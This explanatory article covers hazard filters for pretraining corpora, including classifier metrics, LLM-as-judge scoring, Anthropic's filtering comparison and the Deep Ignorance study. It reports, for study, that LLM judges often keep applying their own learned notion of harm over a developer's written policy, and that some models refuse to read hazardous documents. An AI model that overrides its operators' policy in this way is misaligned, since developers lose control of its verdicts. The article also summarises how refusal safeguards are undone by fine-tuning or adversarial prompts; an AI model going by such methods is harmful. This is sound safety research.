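# Classifiers and language-model judges for finding hazardous documents in pretraining data

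## What a hazard filter has to do

A language model picks up most of its factual knowledge in pretraining, the first phase of training, in which it learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Most of this collection, called the pretraining corpus, comes from the web, and a small share of its documents explain things the developer would rather the model did not learn, such as how to make a biological or chemical weapon. A hazard filter finds those documents before training starts so that the developer can leave them out. The filter is usually built around a hazard classifier, a model that scores how likely each document is to contain the targeted knowledge. The best-documented filters target knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

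### From web crawl to training text

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes how the team built such a corpus. They began with 104 snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and extracted plain text from the HTML, which gave them 252.6 billion documents. They then used filters that needed little compute to remove pages from spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repeated phrases, and pages that a small classifier did not label as English. This left about 38.8 billion documents. Deduplication, which removed exact copies, near copies and repeated passages, reduced this to 9.7 billion. The team sorted these by topic and quality, added academic PDFs, code, mathematics and encyclopaedia articles, and sampled from the combined pool to make a training mix of 5.93 trillion tokens.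 A token is the unit of text a model reads, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. A short later phase, which developers call annealing or midtraining, used another 100 billion tokens of higher-quality and more specialised text.

Other corpora shrink in much the same way. *CuraWeb* (2026) reduced 184.9 billion raw documents to 41.4 billion by removing exact copies, then to 39.1 billion with a blocklist of web addresses.

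A hazard filter can sit anywhere between text extraction and the final mix. *OLMo* (2024), the report on an earlier model from the Allen Institute, lists the steps as language filtering, quality filtering, content filtering, deduplication, mixing and tokenization, and a hazard filter is a type of content filter. There is a good case for running it later, because a filter placed after cleaning and deduplication of the Olmo 3 web data would have about 26 times fewer documents to score than one placed at the start (own arithmetic). It has to run before mixing, because the Olmo 3 team repeated its best web text up to seven times at that step, and a hazardous page still in the pool with a high quality score would have appeared in the training data several times. Midtraining data needs its own pass, since much of it was not in the first pool.

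A document is whatever the collection step delivers as one item, such as a web page, a paper, or a source code file. Documents vary greatly in length.

| Source in the Olmo 3 pool | Documents | Tokens | Tokens per document (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 9.67 billion | 8.14 trillion | about 840 |
| Academic PDFs | 101 million | 972 billion | about 9,600 |
| Papers with LaTeX source | 3.95 million | 21.4 billion | about 5,400 |
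| Code files | 167 million | 137 billion | about 820 |
| Encyclopaedia and textbook pages | 6.67 million | 3.69 billion | about 550 |

The academic PDFs make up 1% of the documents in this pool and 10% of the tokens (own arithmetic), so a filter's error rate can look quite different depending on whether it is measured in documents or tokens. Document length also matters because a filter that works on whole documents must keep or drop all of each one. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) presents evidence that models can learn a capability from short stretches inside a document. Dropping the document to remove such a stretch also removes the harmless text around it.

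### Why remove knowledge when a model can learn to refuse

A developer can also train a finished model to decline dangerous requests. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes data filtering, which limits what a model can do, from refusal training, which shapes how it responds. Refusal training leaves the hazardous knowledge in the model. Users can sometimes get past the refusal with adversarial prompts, and anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can undo it by fine-tuning, or briefly training the model further on their own examples. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing safeguards against such tampering fail within several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer. The paper's own models, trained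 from scratch on filtered text, resisted up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Developers could instead try to delete the knowledge after pretraining, a technique called unlearning, but *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a post from the AI company Anthropic, notes that existing methods struggle to remove harmful content completely without damaging other abilities.

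This advantage has limits. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use hazardous information when someone supplied it in the prompt. How long the protection lasts also seems to depend on how easily an attacker can get the missing data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of prose. The models got worse at viral proteins, but fine-tuning on sequences from the removed virus families restored the lost performance, and this cost only about 80 US dollars in computing even for the largest model. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that good text data would be harder to get. Their example is WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that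 comes with labelled sets of papers. It cost over 200,000 dollars to make, even though it covers only proxy knowledge, which is publishable material close to a dangerous capability that researchers study in place of the dangerous material itself. The protein result is still a reason for caution, but *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), the British government AI Security Institute's own summary of the study, ranks stringent filtering among the most promising safeguards for models with public weights.

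### Scores, thresholds and errors

To turn a classifier's score into a decision, a developer has to pick a threshold, the score above which a document is removed or sent for a further check. *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that the language filter for FineWeb, a large English web corpus, treated a page as English if its score reached 0.65, while the CuraWeb team used a threshold of 0.5 with the same type of classifier. The choice matters more for a hazard filter. O'Brien and colleagues removed 4.96% of the documents in their annealing data with a threshold of 0.0105, and 2.02% with a threshold of 0.5. They chose the lower threshold because they preferred removing too much to missing something.

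Five quantities describe how well a filter does at a given threshold:

- **Prevalence** (*p*) is the share of all documents that are truly hazardous.
- **Recall** (*r*) is the share of truly hazardous documents that the filter flags.
- **The false-positive rate** (*f*) is the share of harmless documents that the filter flags by mistake.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged documents that are truly hazardous.
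- **The F1 score** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is high only when both are high.

Precision follows from the first three. Out of all documents, a share *rp* is hazardous and flagged, and a share *f*(1 − *p*) is harmless and flagged, so

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose one document in 1,000 is hazardous, and a filter has 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, which most people would call good. In a million documents, the filter flags 950 of the 1,000 hazardous ones and misses 50. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so only about 9% of the 10,940 flagged documents are hazardous (own arithmetic). The table below shows results for the same classifier at different prevalences.

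| Prevalence | Precision | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 0.97 |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 0.65 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 0.16 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.02 |

(All values own arithmetic, at 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.)

Researchers often test classifiers on sets in which hazardous documents are common, because rare ones are hard to find. An F1 score from such a set is a poor guide to precision on a real corpus. If one document in 1,000 is hazardous, the filter in the example would need a false-positive rate of roughly 0.1%, a tenth of its current rate, to reach even 50% precision (own arithmetic).

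Low precision matters even though the filter in the example discards only about 1% of the corpus, because the wrongly discarded documents are likely to be concentrated in a few subjects. A classifier for biological weapons will rarely mistake a recipe or a football report for a hazard, and its false alarms will tend to come from microbiology, medicine and chemistry. If all 9,990 of them fell in neighbouring sciences that made up 2% of the million documents, the filter would delete half of those sciences (own arithmetic). Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter mainly harmed their models' performance in chemistry and biology.

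All of these measures assume that someone can say which documents are hazardous, and that is often a matter of judgement. The Frontier Model Forum points out that knowledge of pathogens that helps with vaccines may also help someone modify a dangerous pathogen. It adds that worrying capabilities can emerge from combinations of texts that each look benign. Scoring documents one at a time cannot catch these combinations.

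### Four kinds of scorer

The scorer that needs the least compute is a word list, which flags a document when enough listed terms appear in it. A bag-of-words model learns a weight for each word or short phrase from labelled examples, and largely ignores their order. An encoder is a neural network that reads a whole passage at once and outputs a representation for classification rather than new text, so it can use context that a word count misses. A judge, which needs the most compute, is a large language model. A developer gives it a written policy and asks whether a document violates it.

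### A short history

Developers were filtering the content of web text before weapons became a concern. Early filters targeted toxic language and adult material, and O'Brien and colleagues cite work from 2021 which found that such filtering could lower a dataset's quality and introduce cultural biases. Developers also trained classifiers to estimate whether a page was worth training on. The Olmo 3 team, following a recipe from 2024, trained a small classifier with instructions, explanations and chat conversations as good examples and ordinary web text as bad ones, then used it to score its entire web pool. By then, running a learned classifier over billions of documents was a normal part of making a corpus.

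Filters for weapons knowledge came into public view in 2025. OpenAI reused "the CBRN pre-training filters from GPT-4o", an earlier model, for its open-weight model, according to company documentation quoted in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (Goldman, 2025). So at least one company had such filters before it discussed them much. O'Brien and colleagues found no precise details in several leading developers' public statements about what they had filtered, how, how much, or how they had judged the result. Their own paper and Anthropic's post, both from August 2025, provided some of these details. Practice remains uneven. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for sexual content and personal data, and leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future work.

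Results from toxicity filtering are a poor guide to what a CBRN filter can achieve. Two research groups found that models trained on text without toxic or other harmful content were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training than models trained on unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this happens with tendencies that don't require precise knowledge, such as rudeness or willingness to comply. Scientific facts are precise and come from a small number of documents, so removing those documents should work better. This is a hypothesis, but it fits their results on biology.

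### Three demands in conflict

A filter should catch nearly all hazardous documents. *DETER* (2026), a paper on suppressing chosen knowledge during pretraining, explains that a document the classifier misses remains available for ordinary training, while a false alarm removes text that might have been useful. At web scale, even a small miss rate leaves many hazardous documents in the data. If one in 1,000 of 9.7 billion documents were hazardous, a filter with 95% recall would miss 485,000 hazardous documents (own arithmetic).

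A hazard filter should also spare ordinary science, but lowering its threshold to catch more hazardous documents removes more ordinary science too. How much this matters in practice is not settled. *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's blog post about its study of the same name, reports that removing around 10% of the training data with a word list did little harm on most benchmarks, which persuaded the team that filtering too little is the more common problem. This is encouraging, but the models had 6.9 billion parameters and were not meant to compete with the best of their size. The study's paper also acknowledges that removing so much text could change a model in ways that standard benchmarks do not detect.

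A better classifier could reduce both kinds of error at once, but it may take too much compute to run over a whole corpus. At one second per document, a scorer running on a single machine would need about 300 years to get through the Olmo 3 web pool (own arithmetic). Chen and colleagues judged their most accurate scorer, a prompted large model, too expensive to run over the whole corpus. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to dataset quality as difficulties with filtering at scale. A cascade can ease the conflict between accuracy and compute by using filters that need little compute to choose which documents go on to the more demanding ones. O'Brien and colleagues built one from a word list and an encoder, and only the 8.42% of pretraining documents that the word list flagged went on to the encoder.

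## Large language models prompted as judges

A judge works from a written policy and needs no training for the task. Chen and colleagues, who call the policy a constitution, got their best classification score from a judge. But when they added the judge to the filter for their real pretraining data, the filter no longer reduced their models' knowledge of weapons.

### One judgment, step by step

The prompt usually begins with the policy, which names the subjects the filter covers and describes what to keep and what to remove. The policy for web pages in *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) covers hate and violence, ideological harm such as disinformation, sexual content, illegal activities and self-harm. Within each subject, it separates "topical" pages, which report on or analyse the harm, from "toxic" pages, which promote it or give instructions for it. For example,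 a tutorial on ethical hacking is topical, while a detailed guide to financial fraud is toxic. The policy doesn't cover CBRN weapons, but a CBRN policy has to make a similar distinction, for instance between a history of chemical warfare and instructions for making a chemical weapon.

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, split the judge's task into two steps. The judge first identifies what the text contains, *z* = (category, severity). It then applies the policy *s*, which assigns a label to every such combination, *y* = *μ*ₛ(*z*). Their example is a sentence noting that women have historically faced discrimination. It falls into the category of violence and hate, but it is neutral information, so its severity is low and the policy labels it safe. A judge can go wrong by misreading the text, or by reading it correctly and then assigning a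 different label from the one the policy gives.

The prompt also sets the form of the answer, which at its simplest is one of two words, such as "safe" or "unsafe". Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, asked for a verdict and a short rationale in a fixed format, and had to discard 4.6% of the judge's outputs because a program could not parse them. A similar failure rate across a whole corpus would leave many documents without a verdict, so the developer needs a rule for handling them.

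A developer who wants to set a threshold needs a number instead of a word. A language model produces text by giving every possible next token a probability, and Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, use these probabilities as a score. They end the prompt partway through the answer, at the point where the label should come next, and read off the probabilities of the two permitted labels. The score is

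score = P(unsafe) / (P(unsafe) + P(safe)).

If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.72 and "safe" 0.24, the score is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.24) = 0.75. The developer can then change the threshold without running the judge again.

### Verdicts, scales and scores

A yes-or-no question forces the judge to put every borderline document in one of two classes. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to rate 1,275 difficult chat prompts on a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful. When annotators disagreed, they usually chose neighbouring points. After the researchers merged the scale into two classes, agreement was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A graded scale preserves this uncertainty, and a developer can send documents with middle grades for another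 check.

A scale with only a few steps also offers only a few thresholds. Asking for a rating from 0 to 100 may not solve this. Chegini and colleagues had the reasoning model QwQ-32B state its confidence on this scale, and compared the stated numbers with token probabilities on nine safety datasets. They set each threshold so that at most 1% of harmless texts were flagged. When the model answered directly, the token score caught 30.6% of harmful texts on average and the stated confidence caught 10.0%. On five of the nine datasets, the stated confidence caught none. The two scores mostly ranked texts similarly, but the stated numbers seem to fall into a few discrete levels, which leaves no suitable place for a strict threshold.

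Judges can also compare documents in pairs. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) describes a panel of three judges that compared extracts from Swiss court rulings and picked the more severe extract in each pair. A statistical model then turned each judge's choices into a ranking. The rankings agreed closely, with an average Kendall's tau of about 0.73, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Comparing every pair among *n* documents takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 judgments, or about 210,000 for the 648 extracts in that study's pool (own arithmetic). Full pairwise ranking is therefore more suitable for building a test set than for filtering a corpus.

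### Answering directly or reasoning first

Many prompts ask the model to reason before it answers. This tends to make judges more accurate overall, but Chegini and colleagues found that it can hurt when false alarms have to be rare. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to classify text as safe or unsafe, with and without written reasoning before the label. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the model caught 40.0% of unsafe texts when it answered directly and 13.8% when it reasoned first. They saw the same pattern in models without this training.

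The cause appears to be overconfidence. The researchers interrupted the reasoning after each token and recorded the score. In one case, the judge's probability that a harmless text was unsafe rose from 9% at the start to 99% by the end of the reasoning. The average score across many false alarms rose in the same way. When false alarms score as high as correct detections, raising the threshold cannot separate them.

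This matters for pretraining data, where hazardous documents are rare. If one document in 1,000 were hazardous, the recall figures above would give a precision of about 3.9% for direct answers and 1.4% with reasoning (own arithmetic). The tests used chat prompts and replies, so the exact numbers may not apply to documents. Reasoning caught up at higher false-positive rates, which suggests it is better suited to a judge that reads only documents flagged by an earlier filter, where hazardous documents are more common. Averaging the scores from both modes also worked well in the team's tests on detecting unsupported answers, but it requires running the model twice.

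### What it costs to change the policy

A judge needs no labelled training examples because it has already learned most of what the task requires. Pretraining gave it knowledge of chemistry and biology, and later training taught it to follow instructions and recognise what its developers consider harmful. Ferrao and colleagues tested five general models on five chat-safety benchmarks without training them for the task. The models' average F1 scores ranged from 0.749 to 0.815. The best small model the team trained on its own labels reached 0.836, a modest improvement.

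Developers still need some labels to check whether the judge is right. With a small set of expert labels, they can also estimate the judge's error rates and adjust their counts for those errors, as Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) do in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*.

In principle, changing a judge's policy only requires editing the prompt and running the judge again, while a trained classifier would need new labels and retraining. Judges can also supply those labels, as one did for the general text in O'Brien and colleagues' training set. Both uses depend on the judge following the new policy, and Alloula and colleagues found that judges often don't.

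One study tested 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on human-labelled prompts. Removing the written policy changed accuracy by no more than about 0.02. This might only mean that the policy matched what the models had already learned, so the researchers wrote two policies that departed from it. One classed any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. The other classed every mention of a sensitive category as unsafe, even neutral information. On a multilingual set of prompts, following these policies would have required the judges to change more than 15% of their verdicts, but they changed about 5%.

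The judges could follow an unfamiliar rule when it had nothing to do with safety. Most of them correctly applied a policy under which only ball sports were unsafe, although the Claude models and one other model still misjudged 15% to 45% of cases in which the text was harmful in the ordinary sense. When the researchers then replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed all mention of safety from the prompt, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to the altered policies as before.

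In a hazard filter, the model may therefore apply the definition of harm it learned in training, which can differ considerably from even a carefully written policy. Models learn what is unsafe largely from conversations, where a distressing request may call for a refusal, but a CBRN filter should keep a distressing account of a chemical attack and remove a dry protocol. Neutral class labels are easy to try, but Alloula and colleagues tested them on prompts and chat replies, not on long documents.

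Judges benefit more from information they lack. In the same study, short explanations of slang and events from after the models' training raised the average F1 score by 0.06. Explanations of regional terms did not consistently help, probably because most of the judges had already learned those terms. A glossary of rare technical terms might help a hazard judge, since the model may not have learned them.

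### Anthropic's comparison of six methods

Chen and colleagues tried six ways of finding CBRN text.

| Method | How it scores a document | What runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned constitutional classifier | A language model trained on labelled harmful and harmless examples | A model much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Prompted constitutional classifier | A judge with a CBRN constitution | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
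| Prompted constitutional classifier, version 2 | A judge with a constitution focused on a different aspect of CBRN | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Holdout loss | A comparison of how well two models predict the document | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| fastText | A bag-of-words model that uses pairs of adjacent words | A classifier orders of magnitude cheaper than the small language model |
| Named entities | The density of terms from a list of hazardous entities | String matching, the cheapest method |

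Holdout loss needs no written definition of harm. It uses a "canary" model, which specialises in harmful CBRN text, and a base model, which doesn't. Both try to predict the document, and the developer measures how well they do by perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)),

where *n* is the number of tokens. A model that gave every token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20, and lower values mean better predictions. Suppose a document has a perplexity of 20 under the base model and 10 under the canary. The gap suggests that the document resembles the harmful text the canary has seen. A page of legal boilerplate might have a perplexity of 4 under both models, and the method would leave it alone, because it is easy to predict for reasons unrelated to weapons.

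The team made canaries by fine-tuning a model on harmful documents and by putting harmful documents into the prompt of a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse. Both methods require an existing collection of harmful documents.

The researchers had no labelled documents for comparing the methods, so they made some. For harmless documents, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. For harmful ones, they had a helpful-only version of the same model answer questions from WMDP. The first prompted judge had the highest F1 score, 0.96, and the small fine-tuned classifier came next with 0.94. The team left the list of named entities out of this comparison because it covers only some kinds of harm.

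Running the judge on the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so the team built its filters around the small classifier. They tested the classifier alone, with the named-entity list flagging documents in parallel, and with the judge as a second step. They then trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data, drawing on a larger initial pool so that both sets had the same number of examples.

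To compare models, they counted only the accuracy above chance:

relative score = (accuracy with filtering − chance) / (accuracy without filtering − chance).

A relative score of 1 means that filtering did not change the model's score, and 0 means that the model does no better than guessing. The classifier alone lowered the relative score on CBRN questions. Adding the named-entity list did not consistently improve the trade-off between lowering this score and losing ordinary science. With the judge added, the CBRN score was slightly higher than the unfiltered model's.

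Chen and colleagues therefore chose the small classifier alone. At a threshold of 0.939, the filter lowered accuracy on WMDP by 2.9 percentage points, from 33.7% to 30.8%. The questions have four possible answers, so chance is 25%. Accuracy above chance fell from 8.7 to 5.8 points, which is the reported reduction of 33%.

Both descriptions are correct, but the relative one is sensitive to small errors because the unfiltered model was only 8.7 points above chance. Each accuracy has a stated uncertainty of 0.4 points. If these are independent standard errors, the reduction is 33%, plus or minus about 6 percentage points (own arithmetic). Scores on tests of prose, code and general knowledge did not drop significantly at this threshold, while the results for mathematics were noisy across thresholds.

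### Why the judge made the filter worse

The slight rise in the CBRN score may well be noise. If the runs with the judge had the same uncertainty of 0.4 points, a filter with no effect would often get a relative score between 0.93 and 1.07 (own arithmetic). The loss of the benefit is harder to explain as noise. It could happen if the judge was allowed to clear documents that the classifier had flagged, and cleared many that taught the targeted knowledge.

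Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents may differ too much from the synthetic ones on which they tested the judge. This is plausible, because each synthetic document answers an exam question, while a web page may mention something hazardous in the middle of a long discussion of something else. The two halves of the test set also came from different exams, so a judge could have scored well by recognising the topics WMDP covers, without being able to tell a hazardous document on one of those topics from a harmless one. The judge model had also written the harmless documents, which may have made them easier to recognise.

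However, the small classifier scored slightly lower on the same test and still worked on real data. A difference between synthetic and real documents can explain the result only if it reduces the judge's performance more than the classifier's.

Mendu and colleagues tested a judge on whole web pages, which is rarely done. They used a deliberately broad prompt to pick out, from one million random Common Crawl pages, about 50,000 that might involve one of the five harms they studied. They drew a varied sample from these and added some unrelated pages, for a total of 491, which two experts labelled. On the toxic class, GPT-4 Omni with their prompt reached a precision of 0.87, a recall of 0.79 and an F1 score of 0.83.

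This is well below 0.96, as expected if real pages are harder, but the two scores are not directly comparable because the harms also differ. For illegal activity, the category closest to weapons instructions, precision and recall were both 0.77, with only 21 toxic pages to test on. The team also refined the prompt by testing it on this set of pages, so the results are probably better than they would be on new pages. Precision in particular would be lower on the open web, where toxic pages are rarer than in the sample.

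The prompt did not transfer well to other models. F1 fell to 0.64 for Gemini 2 Flash, 0.35 for Gemma 2 27B and 0.06 for a model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, which found only 3% of the toxic pages. Perspective API, an existing toxicity classifier, scored 0.63 on the same pages. A developer who replaces the model behind a judge therefore has to test the prompt again, and may have to rewrite it.

### Topic and usable detail

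Chen and colleagues also suggest that harm is too nuanced to specify in a short prompt, while a classifier can learn the nuances from labelled examples. Much of the difficulty in a CBRN policy is separating text about a dangerous subject from text that would help someone act. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), a paper on dual-use knowledge, points out that hazardous and harmless science share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure. A document's wording is therefore a weak guide to which kind of text it is.

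Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested whether models can make this distinction. They gave four models the same texts under three separate criteria. The appearance criterion is whether offensive or sensitive wording dominates the text, and the intention criterion is whether the author is promoting harm. The demonstration criterion is whether the text contains methods, steps or details that someone could imitate, which makes it the closest of the three to a hazard policy.

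Existing datasets don't have separate labels for these criteria. The researchers therefore had another model, GPT-4.1, rate each text from 0 to 10 on six properties, then used fixed rules to convert the ratings into labels. A text counted as unsafe under the demonstration criterion if it scored above 3 for a harmful theme and above 4 for either procedural steps or imitable detail.

On OpenAI's moderation dataset, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 43% of the texts that were unsafe under the demonstration criterion, and GPT-5.2 found 67%. Two smaller open models found 74% and 83%, but they were less accurate overall, so they must have raised more false alarms. Under the appearance criterion, the models made the opposite error and often flagged mild, joking or quoted language. A judge that made both kinds of error would remove news and history while keeping some hazardous instructions.

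These numbers warrant some caution. The reference labels come from a language model, and under the demonstration criterion they agreed with labels derived from the dataset's original ones only 70% of the time. The texts are also mostly comments and chat prompts rather than whole pages. But Mendu and colleagues found a related problem with whole pages. Their judge had a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.61 on hate and violence, both below its overall figures, which they attribute to pages that only report a hateful or violent incident.

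Fine-tuning results only partly support Chen and colleagues' suggestion. Ferrao and colleagues fine-tuned two models on their 1,275 prompts, each with a harm label and a description of what the user was trying to do. The average F1 score rose from 0.749 to 0.792 for the weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 0.802 to 0.808 for the stronger one, Gemma 3 12B. Fine-tuning on labelled examples can evidently improve on prompting alone, but the size of the gain depends on the model.

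Alloula and colleagues found that judges resist new policies, which suggests a variant of the explanation. Even if a developer puts a nuanced definition of harm into words, the judge may still apply its own definition. If so, a longer constitution would not necessarily have helped.

The evidence so far does not show which explanation is right, and several may apply at once. A direct test would be to have CBRN experts label a sample of real pretraining documents, then run both the judge and the small classifier on the same sample. Chen and colleagues reviewed some flagged documents by hand and found that the documents matched the information the filter was meant to remove. Reviewing flagged documents can reveal false alarms, but not the hazardous documents that a filter missed.

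### Sensitivity to wording

Two prompts that mean the same thing to a person can produce quite different verdicts. Zhang's study of judge configurations measured this with 12 prompts that all defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the behaviour in question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used all 12 to judge six chat models' responses to 400 harmful requests. For one of those models, DeepSeek V3, the share of responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the prompt.

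Half of the prompts asked the judge to break a response into claims and flag the response if any claim was dangerous, and the other half asked for one overall assessment. This design choice made an average difference of about 3 percentage points. Rewording a prompt without changing its design made an average difference of 10.8 points, and up to 20.1 points for a single model. Prompts that called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist" were consistently stricter than those that called it a "senior AI safety evaluator", though their wording also differed in other ways. The study has no human labels to show which prompts were more accurate.

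Verdicts on chemical and biological requests had a smaller range between prompts, at 4.3 points, but this is nearly four-fifths of the category's average share of harmful responses, 5.5% (own arithmetic). If a filter were equally sensitive to phrasing, rewording its prompt would greatly change how much text it removed.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a similar effect in judges that pick the better of two answers. Switching between two equivalent prompts changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. The sample is small and the task is different, but the result supports evaluating the model and the exact prompt together. A developer should test several phrasings on labelled documents before choosing one, and repeat the test whenever the model or the prompt changes.

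### Documents a judge will not read

Some models refuse to process the material that is most important to read when filtering for hazards. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes a study in which researchers asked models to repeat existing texts. Some replies were refusals, and others were error codes from a content filter. When a model declined because a text was too long, the researchers tried again with only the first 19,000 characters. A judge doesn't have to repeat the document, so refusals over length should be less common, but a similar cut would leave the rest of the document unread.

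Refusals can be hard to detect automatically. The study on social issues searched for typical refusal phrases. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) found replies in which a statement that the model could not help was followed by harmful content, so a phrase search can count a harmful reply as a refusal. A judge with a fixed answer format avoids some of this ambiguity, because any reply without a valid label counts as a missing verdict.

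Missing verdicts are a bigger problem if they are concentrated among hazardous documents, which seems likely when the cause is refusal. Suppose a judge refuses to assess 100 of 1,000 hazardous documents and correctly flags 95% of the rest. If the pipeline keeps documents without a verdict, recall is 85.5%. If it removes them or sends them for another check, it catches 95.5% of the hazardous documents (own arithmetic). Developers who have a helpful-only model could also send the documents to that model.

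## Where the labelled examples come from

A classifier learns from documents already labelled as positives, which it should flag, or negatives, which it should not. Negatives are easy to collect because almost any web page will do, though the most useful ones take more effort. Positives are scarce, so researchers mostly use substitutes.

### Why hazardous documents are scarce

Few web pages contain the targeted knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues' word list flagged 8.42% of their pretraining documents, and a judge classed about 11% of a sample of flagged web documents as positive. If that sample was representative, roughly 1% of the corpus met the judge's standard (own arithmetic). That standard, proxy knowledge in biology, is broad, so documents that would really help someone build a weapon must be much rarer.

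Collecting such documents is also risky, because the collection would be useful to an attacker. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) therefore wrote the test questions in *The WMDP Benchmark* about precursors, neighbours or components of the dangerous knowledge. They removed 122 biology questions that contained sensitive information, and later used them to check whether this proxy knowledge was a good substitute. Two language models scored about as well on the removed questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This suggests that the proxy is reasonable, though the check covered only two models and used questions instead of documents.

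AI companies may have better collections of labelled examples, but outsiders can't examine them. Stella Biderman, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune in 2025 that companies avoid revealing details of their pretraining for competitive and copyright reasons.

To get positive examples, developers can use papers that experts have picked out, have a judge label real web documents, have a model write new documents, or have a model rewrite existing positives.

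### Papers that experts picked out

WMDP comes with two sets of biology papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. The "forget" set has 24,453 papers with proxy knowledge, and the "retain" set has 66,360 papers on general biology. The names come from unlearning, which aims to make a model forget the first kind of text and retain the second. Researchers have to register and apply for access to the forget set.

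O'Brien and colleagues call the labels on these papers "gold", but the labels are less exact than that name suggests because of how the papers were chosen. According to Li, Pan and colleagues, the forget set includes the papers that experts used to write the biology questions. Their description doesn't mention experts grading individual papers. A forget label therefore means that a paper is connected to a risky topic, and some of these papers may contain nothing that a filter should remove. One version of the benchmark has 1,520 biology questions, or about one for every 16 forget papers (own arithmetic), so many of the papers are probably only loosely connected to any question.

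The retain set has the opposite problem. The team sampled it from general biology, then excluded papers that matched keywords for the benchmark's risky topics, which include viral vectors. This tends to remove harmless papers on those topics, such as papers on using viral vectors for gene therapy. These are among the most useful examples for training a classifier.

For cybersecurity, the same team searched GitHub, a site for sharing code, for passages on offensive techniques. They used the language model Mixtral 8x7B as a judge to rate each passage from 0 to 10 for detailed and usable content, and kept only those rated 9 or higher. The harmless passages came from searches on subjects such as databases and operating systems. A classifier trained on these two sets alone would have clear positives and negatives to learn from, but almost no borderline examples.

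The biology examples are also limited in format, since nearly all are scientific papers. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the same knowledge could appear in lecture transcripts, news articles or exam questions. A classifier trained only on papers may perform poorly on these.

### Web documents, synthetic documents and rewrites

Labelling real web documents with a judge addresses the format problem, because the examples come from the same source as the text the filter will classify. The labels will include the judge's mistakes. The developer also has to choose which documents to label, and a method that finds enough hazardous ones will usually favour some kinds over others.

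Synthetic documents are useful when real examples are too rare or too dangerous to collect. A developer can describe the kind of document they want to find and have a model write as many examples as needed. But when the description is clear, the model tends to write obvious examples rather than borderline ones.

According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, developed a list of indicators of worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. Anthropic then used synthetic prompts to train and test a classifier for such conversations. In these tests it caught 94.8% of the harmful queries and raised no false alarms, but in real use it flagged some harmless discussions of current events. Anthropic concluded that real conversations often fall into grey areas that are difficult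 to capture in synthetic data. The classifier was built for chats, but web documents surely have grey areas too.

Rewriting is a compromise between real and fully synthetic examples. A model turns a labelled paper into another kind of document, such as a lecture, so the facts come from a real source and only the format is synthetic. The new document keeps the paper's label, which may be wrong if the model left out the passage that made the paper hazardous or if the paper was mislabelled.

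### The Deep Ignorance training set

O'Brien and colleagues combined papers, rewrites and judge-labelled web documents into a training set of 198,184 documents, of which 67,517 were positive.

| Source | Positive | Negative | Share positive (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled text from WMDP | 15,231 | 59,041 | 21% |
| Rewrites by a language model | 45,801 | 18,575 | 71% |
| Web documents labelled by a judge | 6,485 | 53,051 | 11% |
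| All sources | 67,517 | 130,667 | 34% |

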